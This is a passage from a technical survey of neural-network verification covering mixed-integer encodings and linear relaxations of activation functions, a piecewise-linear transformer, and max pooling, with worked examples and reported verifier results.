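Tjeng and colleagues suggest splitting the input set in half and giving a MILP solver a separate problem for each half. They expect the most benefit where a split makes many neurons stable at once. The two-input networks of Plate and colleagues look like good candidates. In those experiments, Gurobi branched on the binary variables and left 168 of the 1,080 problems unsolved even with tightened bounds. The study did not test whether dividing the square input set into smaller squares would have solved them.

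## The choice of activation function

The big-M encoding extends to any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces. Even with the same pre-activation bounds, these functions differ in how many binary variables each neuron needs and how much error the relaxation adds. The table compares several activations for a neuron with bounds l = −1 and u = 3. The relaxation area is the area of the smallest convex shape containing the function's graph between those bounds.

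| Activation | Output for pre-activation x | Pieces | Binary variables | Relaxation area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(x, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.1 | x if x ≥ 0, otherwise 0.1x | 2 | 1 | 1.35 |
| Absolute value | max(x, −x) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Clipped ReLU, cap 2 | max(x, 0), but at most 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Step | 1 if x ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | curved | no exact encoding | – |

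The number of binary variables is for the case where the bounds leave every piece possible. Comparing areas is fair only between functions whose outputs have a similar scale. The step function's outputs differ by at most 1, so an area of 2 is much worse for it than for the clipped ReLU.

Verifiers do not always use the smallest shape. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, bound the absolute value from above by a horizontal line, which in this example is at 3. The sloping line from (−1, 1) to (3, 3) is also a valid upper bound and is never higher. Using the horizontal line instead increases the area between the function and its upper bound from 3 to 7.

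### Leaky ReLU

A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on all the training data has no gradient, so it stops learning. Leaky ReLU avoids this by returning αx instead of 0 when x is negative, for some slope α between 0 and 1. Its encoding is a small change to the one for ReLU:

- y ≥ αx
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ αx + (1 − α)·u·a
- y ≤ x − (1 − α)·l·(1 − a)

With a = 0, the first and third constraints force y = αx, and the second then requires x ≤ 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth force y = x, and the first requires x ≥ 0.

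The effect on the relaxation follows from writing the function as

αx + (1 − α)·max(x, 0).

A leaky ReLU, which outputs x for positive x and αx for negative x, equals αx + (1 − α)·ReLU(x). The first term is linear, so the relaxation represents it exactly, and all the error comes from the second. For inputs between l < 0 and u > 0, every vertical distance in the triangle is therefore 1 − α times that of an ordinary ReLU. The maximum error is −(1 − α)·lu/(u − l) and the area is −(1 − α)·lu/2. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) uses this triangle in its verifier. The same formula covers the absolute value, which has α = −1 and so twice the error of a ReLU.

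The small network from the branch-and-bound example shows the effect of a leaky slope. Its output is z = −h₁ − h₂, the true minimum is −4, and with ReLUs the first relaxation gives only z ≥ −6. With leaky ReLUs of slope α, the top edge of each triangle is h ≤ 2(1 − α) + x·(1 + α)/2, where x is p + q for one neuron and p − q for the other. Adding the two edges gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 4(1 − α) + (1 + α)·p. Since p is at most 2, the relaxation gives z ≥ −6 + 2α. The true minimum is still −4, so the gap is 2(1 − α). With any slope above 0.5, the relaxation is enough to prove z > −5 without a search. The common slope of 0.01 improves the bound by only 0.02.

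A disadvantage of leaky ReLU is that its neurons never switch off completely. If a neuron's pre-activation x lies between −10 and −2, a ReLU outputs exactly 0, and the encoding can drop the neuron along with its outgoing weights. A leaky ReLU with α = 0.1 outputs 0.1x, which ranges from −1 to −0.2. The neuron still needs no binary variable, but it stays in the encoding as a linear term. If a neuron in the next layer adds up 100 such outputs, interval arithmetic widens its range by 80, whereas 100 ReLUs would add nothing. Linear programs and bound propagation lose less precision because they represent how 0.1x depends on earlier layers, but they have more terms to process.

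Unstable leaky neurons also have wider output ranges, from αl to u instead of from 0 to u. For given bounds, leaky ReLU makes the triangles smaller, but it can make the bounds in later layers wider. Which effect is larger depends on how many neurons would be off with ordinary ReLU.

Antal and colleagues also describe an exact method that works without big-M constraints. It passes the set of possible values through the network and splits it in two at each unstable neuron. On the negative side of the split, the method sets the neuron's value to zero for a ReLU or multiplies it by α for a leaky ReLU. With either activation, the number of sets can double at every unstable neuron. The method needs no finite bounds in principle, because it handles each piece separately, but their implementation supports only bounded inputs.

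### Slopes learned in training

In a parametric ReLU, the slope α is learned during training, like a weight. Leofante, Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023) used this to make networks easier to verify in *Verification-friendly Networks*. According to SAIL, their research group at Imperial College London, they add a training penalty that pushes the slopes towards values with less relaxation error. This can work because, by the triangle formula, the error falls as α approaches 1, and at α = 1 the neuron is linear and has no error. A network made only of linear neurons would be a single linear map, so training has to keep the network nonlinear enough for the task.

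Leofante and colleagues tested the networks with a verifier based on symbolic interval propagation, a form of bound propagation. Verification needed about a tenth of the computation required for ReLU networks and had 30–100% fewer timeouts, with no loss of accuracy. Combining the method with adversarial training improved certified robustness by up to 36% over ReLU networks with adversarial training alone.

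These gains come from the learned slopes and the penalty together, so they don't show how much the change of activation contributes alone. A penalty on relaxation error can also work on ordinary ReLU networks, as in Tsay's experiments. The benefit could be smaller for a MILP solver, which still needs one binary variable for every unstable neuron unless that neuron's slope is exactly 1. Tsay's penalty on looseness had the same limitation.

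### Clipped ReLU

Bounds in a ReLU network tend to grow from layer to layer, partly because a ReLU's output has no upper limit. A clipped ReLU adds one. It returns 0 for negative x, x itself up to a cap C, and C for anything higher. Plate and colleagues encode it with two binary variables:

- 0 ≤ y ≤ C·a₁
- y ≤ u·a₁
- y ≤ x − l·(1 − a₁)
- y ≥ C·a₂
- y ≥ x − (u − C)·a₂
- a₁ ≥ a₂

If a₁ and a₂ are both 0, then y = 0 and the fifth constraint requires x ≤ 0. If a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, the third and fifth constraints force y = x, and the first keeps this value at or below C. If both are 1, then y = C and the third constraint requires x ≥ C. The last constraint excludes a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1, so each piece of the function has one combination. With a shift, the same encoding covers hard tanh, which limits x to the range from −1 to 1.

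Plate and colleagues tested ReLUs capped at 2 and at 5 when minimising networks with two inputs. A cap of 2 reduced the average distance between the pre-activation bounds to 0.415 of the ReLU figure, a larger reduction than bound tightening achieved, and a cap of 5 reduced it to 0.560. The bounds also stayed roughly constant across the layers instead of growing exponentially. Yet the solving time fell only to 0.931 of the ReLU figure with a cap of 2 and to 0.974 with a cap of 5. Gurobi solved 609 of 720 problems with a cap of 2, 606 with a cap of 5 and 608 with plain ReLUs.

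Plate and colleagues attribute the small gain to a trade-off. Clipping narrows the bounds, but each neuron can need a second binary variable, and the clipped networks had 6–9% more linear regions. A clipped neuron can also be unstable where a ReLU would be stable. For example, if a neuron's input is bounded between 1 and 3, a ReLU is always active, but with a cap of 2 the solver still has to determine whether the neuron has reached the cap.

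The shape of the relaxation also limits the gain from clipping. If u is above C, the LP relaxation of a clipped neuron is a quadrilateral with corners (l, 0), (0, 0), (u, C) and (C, C). Its area is C·(u − l − C)/2, compared with −lu/2 for the ReLU's triangle, so clipping reduces the area only when l is below −C. With bounds of −20 and 20, a cap of 2 reduces the area from 200 to 38. With bounds of −1 and 3, the same cap increases it from 1.5 to 2. Clipping therefore tightens the relaxation of neurons with very wide bounds but can loosen it for neurons with narrow bounds.

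Penalising the absolute size of the weights during training had a far larger effect in the same study, cutting the solving time to between 2.8% and 28% of its former value, depending on the penalty's strength.

### Binarised networks

A sign activation outputs 1 if its pre-activation is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Binarised networks use it in every hidden layer and also restrict the weights to −1, 0 and 1. A device can then do most of the arithmetic with single-bit operations, which saves memory and power. In practice, the relaxation of these networks is very loose, although their binary hidden outputs seem convenient for a solver.

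Let a be 1 if the neuron outputs 1, and 0 if it outputs −1. When the pre-activation x is a whole number between l and u, two constraints are enough:

- x ≥ l·(1 − a)
- x ≤ −1 + (u + 1)·a

The constraints require x to lie between 0 and u when a = 1, and between l and −1 when a = 0. This encoding relies on x being a whole number. If x could be any real number, constraints that allow the output −1 for every x just below zero would also have to allow it at zero, where the true output is 1. In a binarised network with whole-number constants, the sums in later layers cannot fall between −1 and 0. The first layer receives pixel values in steps of 1/255, so its sums have a similar but narrower gap.

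If a sign neuron adds up 100 inputs that are each 1 or −1, then l = −100 and u = 100. At x = 0 the true value of a is 1, but the relaxation allows anything from 1/101 to 1, and raising l to −1 does not change this range. When one bound is close to zero, relaxing a ReLU adds almost no error, but relaxing a sign neuron can still give an error of nearly its full output range because its output jumps.

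In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) measured the gap between the relaxation's bound and the exact optimum on nine MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers and test errors between 2.3% and 7.5%. They limited the total change over all pixels rather than the change to each pixel. With the standard constraints, the gap ranged from 116% to 180% and was largest for the largest network.

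Kim and Luedtke offer two remedies. One replaces the usual approach of solving a separate problem for each of the nine rival digits with a single search that also chooses the rival. It adds a binary variable for each rival and requires exactly one of these variables to be 1. On the largest network, this reduced the average time from 2,852 to 711 seconds.

Their second remedy works through the network one layer at a time. For each neuron, it checks whether any still-possible output of the previous layer could turn the neuron on, and whether any could turn it off. If only one of these can happen, the method fixes the neuron's binary variable. It then looks for pairs of neurons that exclude each other. For example, if two neurons can never be on together, it adds a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. Each check covers a single layer and contains no big-M constraints, so it is much easier to solve than the full problem.

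The table shows the results for four of the nine networks. All the figures already include the single search over rivals.

| Hidden layers | Gap, standard | Gap, neurons fixed | Gap, pairs added | Seconds, standard | Seconds, neurons fixed | Seconds, pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 116% | 33% | 18% | 29 | 6 | 7 |
| 300, 200 | 131% | 50% | 31% | 780 | 58 | 63 |
| 300, 200, 100 | 151% | 82% | 26% | 612 | 130 | 56 |
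| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 180% | 109% | 14% | 1,184 | 276 | 68 |

On the networks with two hidden layers, fixing neurons accounts for nearly all the speedup, and searching for pairs takes about as much time as it saves. The search becomes worthwhile with more layers. On the largest network, it reduced the number of runs that reached the one-hour limit from 9 of 25 to 1.

Even so, the perturbations that the method can verify are small. For the largest network, the average total change that Gurobi could verify rose from 2.17 to 3.88, which is not quite enough to turn four black pixels white. On the smallest network, the limit was 7.23 with every method.

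Kim and Luedtke also tested constraints that give the tightest possible relaxation of each neuron, similar to Anderson and colleagues' ideal formulation for ReLU. That formulation had produced large speed-ups, but Kim and Luedtke's constraints left the gap almost unchanged and made solving slower. Since constraints on pairs of neurons reduced the gap so much, most of the looseness in these networks probably comes from ignoring how neurons depend on one another.

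Other researchers translate binarised networks into Boolean formulas and solve them with a satisfiability solver. Kim and Luedtke prefer integer programming because it adapts easily to different ways of measuring the change to an image.

### Smooth activations

No MILP can encode sigmoid, tanh or GELU exactly, because their graphs are curved. Fixing all the binary variables in an encoding leaves only linear constraints, and the pairs (x, y) that satisfy them form a convex shape with straight edges. If the encoding is exact, this shape must lie on the function's graph, so on a curved stretch it can only be a single point. With k binary variables there are at most 2ᵏ such shapes, so they can cover only finitely many points of a curved stretch.

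One workaround is to approximate the curve with straight pieces. On an interval of width h, the line joining the curve's two ends differs from it by at most h²/8 times the largest absolute value of the second derivative. For the sigmoid that value is about 0.096, so pieces of width 1 give an error of up to 0.012. By this formula, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001 between −4 and 4 takes 28 equal pieces, or 79 for tanh, which bends more sharply. An encoding like the one for clipped ReLU would then need 27 binary variables per sigmoid neuron, or 78 per tanh neuron, when the neuron's bounds cover that whole range. More compact encodings are possible, since five binary variables are enough to number 28 pieces.

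The encoding must also allow for the approximation error, or the solver will analyze a slightly different network. It can do this by letting y lie anywhere within 0.001 of the straight pieces. A proof then holds for the original network. A counterexample might exist only because of the allowance, so the verifier has to run it through the original network. If it isn't a counterexample there, the question remains open until the verifier tries again with more pieces.

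Branch and bound can also work on the curve directly. The verifier encloses the function between straight lines and, if the bound is too weak, splits the neuron's input range and draws tighter lines on each part. For the sigmoid between 0 and 4, the line joining the ends is up to 0.14 below the curve. After a split at 2, the largest distance is 0.04 on the left half and 0.02 on the right. One split at zero makes a ReLU linear on each side, but splitting a sigmoid only reduces the error, to about a quarter each time a short interval is halved. The search can therefore settle properties that hold or fail by some margin, but it may never finish when the minimum margin is exactly zero.

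Shmuel and Katz note that verifiers mostly use case splitting for piecewise-linear activation functions but have also applied it successfully to general ones. A verifier can support smooth functions without being complete for them. Henriksen and Lomuscio's *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* introduced VeriNet, which is complete for ReLU networks but only sound for sigmoid and tanh networks.

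Each new activation also needs its own rule for drawing valid lines above and below the curve. GELU, for example, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. It dips to about −0.17 for negative x before it rises, and it changes from curving downwards to curving upwards and back again. Experts usually work out such rules by hand and prove them correct. *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) automates this by learning a rule from examples. The learned lines can cut through the curve, so the method also computes a limit on how far they cross it.

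Designers who control the training can avoid these complications by using a piecewise-linear substitute. Hard tanh and hard sigmoid have three pieces each, so they can be encoded exactly with at most two binary variables per neuron.

### A transformer built from piecewise-linear parts

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain several smooth operations. Their feed-forward layers commonly use GELU as the activation, their attention layers use softmax to turn scores into weights for how much each earlier token contributes, and layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) replaced GELU with leaky ReLU and softmax with sparsemax, and tried both a piecewise-linear normalisation and no normalisation.

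Sparsemax subtracts the same number τ from every score and sets negative results to zero, with τ chosen so that the resulting weights add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, τ is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Each sparsemax weight is ReLU(score − τ), so an encoding needs at most one binary variable per score, plus an equation that makes the weights add up to 1. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) used integer programming on networks with a sparsemax layer that divided items among bidders.

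Attention is not piecewise-linear even with sparsemax, because its scores are products of queries and keys that both depend on the input, and the layer then multiplies the resulting weights by values that also depend on the input. A MILP cannot express such products exactly. Somani used an SMT solver, which checks logical formulas that can include them.

The small model had about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It learned to close a quotation with the matching quotation mark and to close a bracket with the matching bracket. For each task, Somani verified a circuit, meaning a few of the network's connections with the rest set to zero. The quotation circuit had three connections and the bracket circuit had six. The solver proved four properties:

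- On all 128 possible inputs, the circuit chooses the same token as a short reference program.
- Changes that are irrelevant to the task don't affect the choice.
- Removing any one connection changes the choice for at least one input.
- The choice stays the same when every coordinate of the circuit's final internal vector changes by up to 0.01.

Running the 128 inputs would have settled the first property. The last covers infinitely many cases, so it requires a proof. It was also the one the verifier could not fully check when Somani retrained the model with the piecewise-linear normalisation. For 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, the allowed change could cross from one linear piece of the normalisation to another. The verifier followed only one piece, so it returned no answer for those inputs. Removing the normalisation solved the problem and reduced the encoding from about 113,000 to 66,000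 logical statements per connection.

Somani then trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2. Their attention layers work with vectors of 768 numbers, and the products in those layers made a direct encoding intractable. Somani replaced the attention in one circuit with a fixed program that selects tokens by their identity and position. For any one prompt, the selection is then constant and the sign of every leaky ReLU's input is known, so the circuit reduces to a linear calculation. The verifier checked all four properties on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds without search. This result applies only to the modified circuit on those prompts.

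The table shows how much the new components worsened language modelling before Somani installed the program. Loss and perplexity both measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Loss on OpenWebText | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 3.134 | 52.98 |
| Sparsemax | 3.197 | 55.72 |
| Sparsemax and leaky ReLU | 3.197 | 57.19 |
| Sparsemax and leaky ReLU, normalisation removed | 3.206 | 52.51 |

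On OpenWebText, sparsemax raised the loss by 0.063, which corresponds to about 6.5% higher perplexity, and adding leaky ReLU made no measurable difference. On WikiText-103, sparsemax raised the perplexity by 2.7, and leaky ReLU raised it by about another 1.5. The model without normalisation did better than the baseline on WikiText-103, but it had 5,000 additional training steps, which may explain part of the improvement.

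## Max pooling, average pooling and strided convolution

The activation functions in the previous section act on one number at a time, but image networks also contain layers that reduce several numbers to one. A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image and produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, for each filter. Designers commonly shrink these grids in one of three ways. Max pooling divides a grid into small windows, typically 2×2, and keeps the largest number in each. Average pooling keeps the mean of each window. Strided convolution moves the filter two or more pixels at a time instead of one, so the layer produces a smaller grid.

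Average pooling and strided convolution are linear. The mean of four numbers is y = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4, which is a single equation in a MILP. Each output of a strided convolution is a weighted sum of its inputs. Neither operation adds a binary variable or any relaxation error of its own. If another linear layer follows average pooling, the two can merge, since a weighted sum of averages is a weighted sum of the original numbers. Max pooling is only piecewise-linear, so encoding it takes more than a linear equation.

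### Encoding a maximum

A maximum has one linear piece for each of its inputs. Suppose y = max(x₁, ..., xₘ), where each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, and let Mᵢ be the largest upper bound among the inputs other than xᵢ. Tjeng and colleagues give each input a binary variable aᵢ and use these constraints:

- y ≥ xᵢ for every i
- y ≤ xᵢ + (Mᵢ − lᵢ)·(1 − aᵢ) for every i
- a₁ + ... + aₘ = 1

The variable that equals 1 marks the largest input. If a₁ = 1, the first two constraints force y = x₁, and y ≥ xᵢ then requires x₁ to be at least as large as every other input. The upper constraints for the other inputs have no effect, because their right-hand sides are at least Mᵢ, which is at least u₁. Since the variables add up to 1, the last one follows from the rest, so encoding the maximum of m inputs involves m − 1 independent binary variables.

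Bunel and colleagues describe a version that replaces Mᵢ with the largest upper bound among all the inputs. This loosens the constraint for the input with that bound and leaves the others unchanged.

An input that can never win doesn't need a variable. Tjeng and colleagues drop every input whose upper bound is no higher than the largest lower bound in the window. Take four inputs with these bounds:

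- x₁ in [0, 1]
- x₂ in [0.2, 0.6]
- x₃ in [0.7, 1.5]
- x₄ in [−1, 0.5]

The largest lower bound is 0.7, from x₃. Neither x₂ nor x₄ can exceed it, so only x₁ and x₃ survive. Writing a for a₁ and 1 − a for a₃, the upper constraints become

- y ≤ x₁ + 1.5·(1 − a)
- y ≤ x₃ + 0.3·a

One binary variable is now enough. With Bunel and colleagues' constants, the 0.3 would be 0.8. If the upper bound of x₁ were 0.7 or less, x₁ would drop out too, and the window would reduce to y = x₃.

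The encoding of a network without pooling layers can still include a maximum, because the property being checked may require one. In a robustness check on a digit classifier, the highest score among the incorrect digits is a maximum of nine scores, and Tjeng and colleagues use the same reasoning to rule out incorrect digits before the search. Bunel and colleagues use a maximum to encode properties that contain "or", since at least one of several numbers is positive exactly when their maximum is positive.

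### Rewriting a maximum as ReLUs

A verifier that supports only ReLUs can still handle max pooling, because

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

A 2×2 window takes three such steps, one for each pair of inputs and one for the two resulting maxima. Bunel and colleagues needed these steps to run Reluplex, an early verifier that did not support max pooling. Their version also passes x₂ through a ReLU, but that ReLU is always active, so it adds no decision.

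For two inputs, rewriting loses nothing compared with the direct encoding. In the example, x₁ − x₃ lies between −1.5 and 0.3, and the big-M constraints for a ReLU with those bounds are the same as the two upper constraints above. With four inputs, the relaxation becomes looser. Suppose all four lie between 0 and 1. Adding the four upper constraints of the direct encoding gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4 + 0.75.

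With ReLUs, the relaxation lets the first pair's maximum reach (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, and the same goes for the second pair. Comparing the two winners adds another error of the same kind, and the result is

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4 + 1.

When every input is 0, the true maximum is 0, but the direct encoding allows values up to 0.75 and the three ReLUs allow values up to 1, the highest value the window could produce for any input. The ReLU bound rises to 1.5 if the verifier applies interval arithmetic to x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0) without recognising it as a maximum. The verifier then treats the two terms as independent and computes an upper bound of 2 for each pair's maximum.

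The three ReLUs also have eight on/off patterns, though only four inputs could be the maximum. Once the solver has determined which pair contains the maximum, the comparison within the other pair no longer matters, so a solver that branches on that comparison first wastes a split.

### Tighter relaxations

Neither encoding gives the tightest relaxation that the input bounds allow. A better one starts from a number λ that is at least as large as every lower bound. The maximum cannot exceed λ by more than the inputs exceed it in total, so

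y ≤ λ + Σ max(xᵢ − λ, 0).

Each term in the sum is a ReLU, and the top edge of its triangle turns the whole expression into a linear bound:

y ≤ λ + Σ max(uᵢ − λ, 0)·(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

Inputs whose upper bound is below λ contribute nothing, so they drop out automatically.

Several published relaxations are this formula with different values of λ. DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method, in effect sets λ to the largest upper bound, which leaves only the constant bound y ≤ λ. CNN-Cert, a verifier for convolutional networks, computes an intermediate value. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents MaxLin, whose upper bound is equivalent to setting λ to the second-largest upper bound. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) presents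 CNN-Abs, a tool that uses up to three values at once: the largest lower bound, the smallest upper bound that is not below it, and the second-largest upper bound.

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced the verifier Planet, whose relaxation is the oldest in the comparison. The relaxation uses only lower bounds, which amounts to setting λ to the largest lower bound and treating every upper bound as infinite.

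The table applies each method to x₁ and x₃ from the example, after x₂ and x₄ are eliminated. It gives the highest output that the upper bound allows at each corner of their ranges.

| Upper bound | x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0.7 | x₁ = 1, x₃ = 0.7 | x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1.5 | x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Planet | 0.70 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| DeepPoly | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
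| CNN-Cert, big-M or ReLUs | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| MaxLin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| CNN-Abs | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

CNN-Abs is exact at every corner, so with two surviving inputs it gives the smallest convex shape that contains the maximum. In the earlier case of four inputs between 0 and 1, its constraint with λ = 0 is y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, which is also exact when every input is 0. An LP can include all of these constraints, but bound propagation uses only one upper and one lower linear bound per neuron. MaxLin uses an upper bound whose highest value is as low as possible. Its lower bound is y ≥ xᵢ for the input whose range has the highest midpoint, which is x₃ in the example.

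Xiao and colleagues inserted MaxLin's upper line into existing verifiers and changed nothing else, which isolates its effect fairly well. They measured the largest pixel change that each method could prove harmless, averaged over ten images per network. On a five-layer MNIST network, this limit rose from 0.0129 with CNN-Cert's bounds to 0.0271 with MaxLin's, an increase of 111% and the largest in the study. On an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, it rose from 0.00056 to 0.00085. Computing time was about the same or lower. In a second comparison, MaxLin's limits were 14–62% higher than those from DeepPoly's bounds on all eleven networks. They were mostly less than 7% higher than those of 3DCertify, which searches for a good upper line for each window, and slightly lower on one network, but MaxLin ran up to five times faster.

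The gain from CNN-Abs's relaxation is harder to isolate because the tool's larger experiments combine it with a second technique, which temporarily removes neurons from the network. In a toy network with two overlapping maxima, the new constraints lowered the output's upper bound from 7 to 6.5, while the best earlier relaxation did no better than interval arithmetic.

### When the inputs share pixels

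All of these relaxations treat the numbers in a window as if they varied independently, but in a convolutional network, neighboring numbers are computed from overlapping inputs. With a 3×3 filter, two horizontally adjacent outputs share six of their nine input pixels. If the pooling layer comes directly after the convolution, every number in the window is a linear function of the same inputs, and Anderson and colleagues use this to tighten the encoding.

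Let the window contain the linear functions f₁, ..., fₘ, and let Dⱼₖ be the largest value that fₖ − fⱼ can take within the input ranges. Their basic formulation keeps y ≥ fₖ for every k and replaces the upper constraints with

y ≤ fⱼ + Σₖ Dⱼₖ·aₖ for every j.

If aₖ = 1, the constraint with j = k becomes y ≤ fₖ, because Dₖₖ is 0. The others become y ≤ fⱼ + Dⱼₖ, which y = fₖ always satisfies, so the encoding is exact. In place of Dⱼₖ, Tjeng and colleagues use Mⱼ − lⱼ, the gap if one function were at its maximum while the other was at its minimum.

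For example, let f₁ = p + q and f₂ = p + 0.5, with p and q between 0 and 1. The functions range over [0, 2] and [0.5, 1.5], so both of Tjeng's constants are 1.5. But p cancels in the difference, so neither function can exceed the other by more than 0.5. At p = q = 0, the true maximum is 0.5, which is also the largest value the relaxation allows with Anderson's constants. With Tjeng's constants, it allows values up to 1.

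Anderson and colleagues get the tightest possible relaxation of the whole window by adding a larger family of constraints, in which each input may take its weight from a different function. With n inputs and m functions there are mⁿ such constraints, so the solver adds only those that the current solution violates, as with the ideal formulation for a single ReLU. The relaxation remains the tightest possible after the solver fixes some of the binary variables. Anderson and colleagues timed only ReLU networks, so they did not measure how much the formulation speeds up the solver on networks with max pooling.

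### Counting the decisions

The number of binary variables depends on the order of the layers as well as the type of pooling. Suppose a convolution with 16 filters produces a 28×28×16 feature map, or 12,544 numbers, and the network shrinks it to 14×14×16, or 3,136 numbers. The table gives the worst case, in which every ReLU is unstable and no input to a maximum can be dropped. Each maximum over four inputs counts as three independent binary variables.

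| Order of layers | ReLUs | Maxima | Independent binary variables | Patterns per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, ReLU, average pooling | 12,544 | 0 | 12,544 | 16 |
| Convolution, ReLU, max pooling | 12,544 | 3,136 | 21,952 | 64 |
| Convolution, max pooling, ReLU | 3,136 | 3,136 | 12,544 | 8 |
| Strided convolution, ReLU | 3,136 | 0 | 3,136 | 2 |

The second and third rows describe the same function. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to the largest number in a window gives the same result as applying it to all four and then taking the largest. Anyone encoding a trained network can therefore move the max pooling before the ReLU, which removes 9,408 ReLUs without affecting accuracy.

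The ReLU and the maximum can be merged into a single function, max(f₁, f₂, f₃, f₄, 0). This is a maximum of five linear functions, one of which is always zero, so Anderson's formulation applies directly. Each window still has four independent binary variables, but the number of patterns falls from eight to five, because the output is either zero or one of the four values f₁ to f₄.

With average pooling, the ReLU cannot be moved after the pooling. If a window contains 2, −2, 0 and 0, applying the ReLU first gives an average of 0.5, while averaging first gives 0. The encoding therefore has to keep all four ReLUs, even though the pooling itself is linear.

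For this reason, average pooling isn't always the easiest to encode. In the worst case it needs as many independent binary variables as max pooling placed before the ReLU, and it has more patterns per window. It can also need more binary variables when the bounds are tight. Suppose the four numbers in the earlier example are pre-activations, and the upper bound of x₁ drops to 0.6. With max pooling first, x₃ is always the largest and always positive, so the window needs no binary variable. With average pooling, x₄ still ranges from −1 to 0.5, so its ReLU needs one. But if all four numbers are certain to be positive and their ranges overlap, average pooling needs no binary variables and max pooling needs up to three.

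Average pooling before the ReLU, if the network is trained that way, reduces the number of ReLUs to 3,136. A convolution followed by averaging is equivalent to a strided convolution with a larger filter. For instance, a 3×3 filter and a 2×2 average combine into a 4×4 filter with a stride of 2. Training the strided filter directly leaves its weights less constrained and requires the same number of ReLUs.

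Strided convolution has the lowest worst-case count in the table by a factor of four, although the actual count depends on how many neurons are unstable. The saving disappears if the designer adds enough filters to make up for the lost positions, since 64 filters with a stride of 2 again produce 12,544 ReLUs.

### How verifiers handle max pooling

Ehlers designed Planet to branch on a maximum directly, by trying each input as the largest. He tested it on a small MNIST classifier with 48 pooling windows of 16 inputs each and 18 ReLUs, which gives up to 2²¹⁰ combinations of largest inputs and ReLU states. Planet took 107 seconds to prove that changing the pixels by up to 8%, except near the border, could not make the network classify one image of a 3 as a 4. With changes of up to 12%, it reached its four-hour time limit. On a smaller collision-prediction network with max pooling, Gurobi was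 too slow to be practical with a plain encoding. When Ehlers added Planet's relaxation of the network as extra constraints, Gurobi became faster than Planet on most problems.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also supports max pooling. Ostrovsky and colleagues tested it on three MNIST networks with max pooling, using 100 images per network. Each check considered only one rival digit and had a one-hour limit. Marabou settled 100, 96 and 76 of the checks on the three networks when pixels could change by up to 0.01, and 71, 9 and 1 when they could change by up to 0.03.

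CNN-Abs improved the second set of figures to 87, 22 and 5. It uses Marabou for the search but first cuts the connections leading into a late max-pooling layer and lets the layer's outputs take any values within their proved bounds. A proof for this smaller network also holds for the original. If the smaller network yields a counterexample that does not work on the original, the tool restores some connections and tries again. Of the 900 checks, CNN-Abs settled 573 and Marabou settled 506. On the checks that both settled, CNN-Abs took 16% less time on average. Most of the gain was in proofs, since finding a counterexample usually required restoring the whole network.

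Bound-propagation tools have had more trouble with max pooling. In *CAPM*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested α,β-CROWN on networks with max pooling. Branch and bound needed more than 13 gigabytes of graphics memory or more than five minutes per image, so they counted every image that required it as unverified. By this count, α,β-CROWN verified between 0% and 37% of MNIST images, but those figures reflect only its first bound and are weak evidence of what a full search could prove. They are also results for the software as it was in 2024.

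CAPM is an incomplete verifier that rewrites each maximum as a chain of ReLUs. The chain starts from 0 and compares one input at a time with the largest value so far. This rewriting can produce loose intervals, so CAPM computes bounds on the running maximum directly from the largest lower bound and largest upper bound of the inputs seen so far.

Bai and colleagues compared CAPM with DeepPoly and with PRIMA, which relaxes several neurons jointly. On MNIST, PRIMA verified at least as many images as CAPM on every network, but CAPM was 3 to 200 times faster. On a small CIFAR-10 network with pixel changes of up to 0.0024, CAPM verified 87.5% of images, compared with 26% for PRIMA and 25% for DeepPoly. On a large CIFAR-10 network, PRIMA took 6.5 days for 100 images, and CAPM was about 40 times faster. These gains do not show that a chain of ReLUs is a better relaxation, because the tools differ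 in much more than how they handle max pooling, and for two inputs the chain is no tighter than big-M.

Xiao and colleagues also report that MaxLin verified more images in less time than α,β-CROWN and another branch-and-bound verifier, MN-BaB. An incomplete method can verify more images than a complete one only if the complete one runs out of time or memory. This gives designers who need complete verification a practical reason to avoid max pooling, in addition to the number of binary variables.

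### Effect on accuracy

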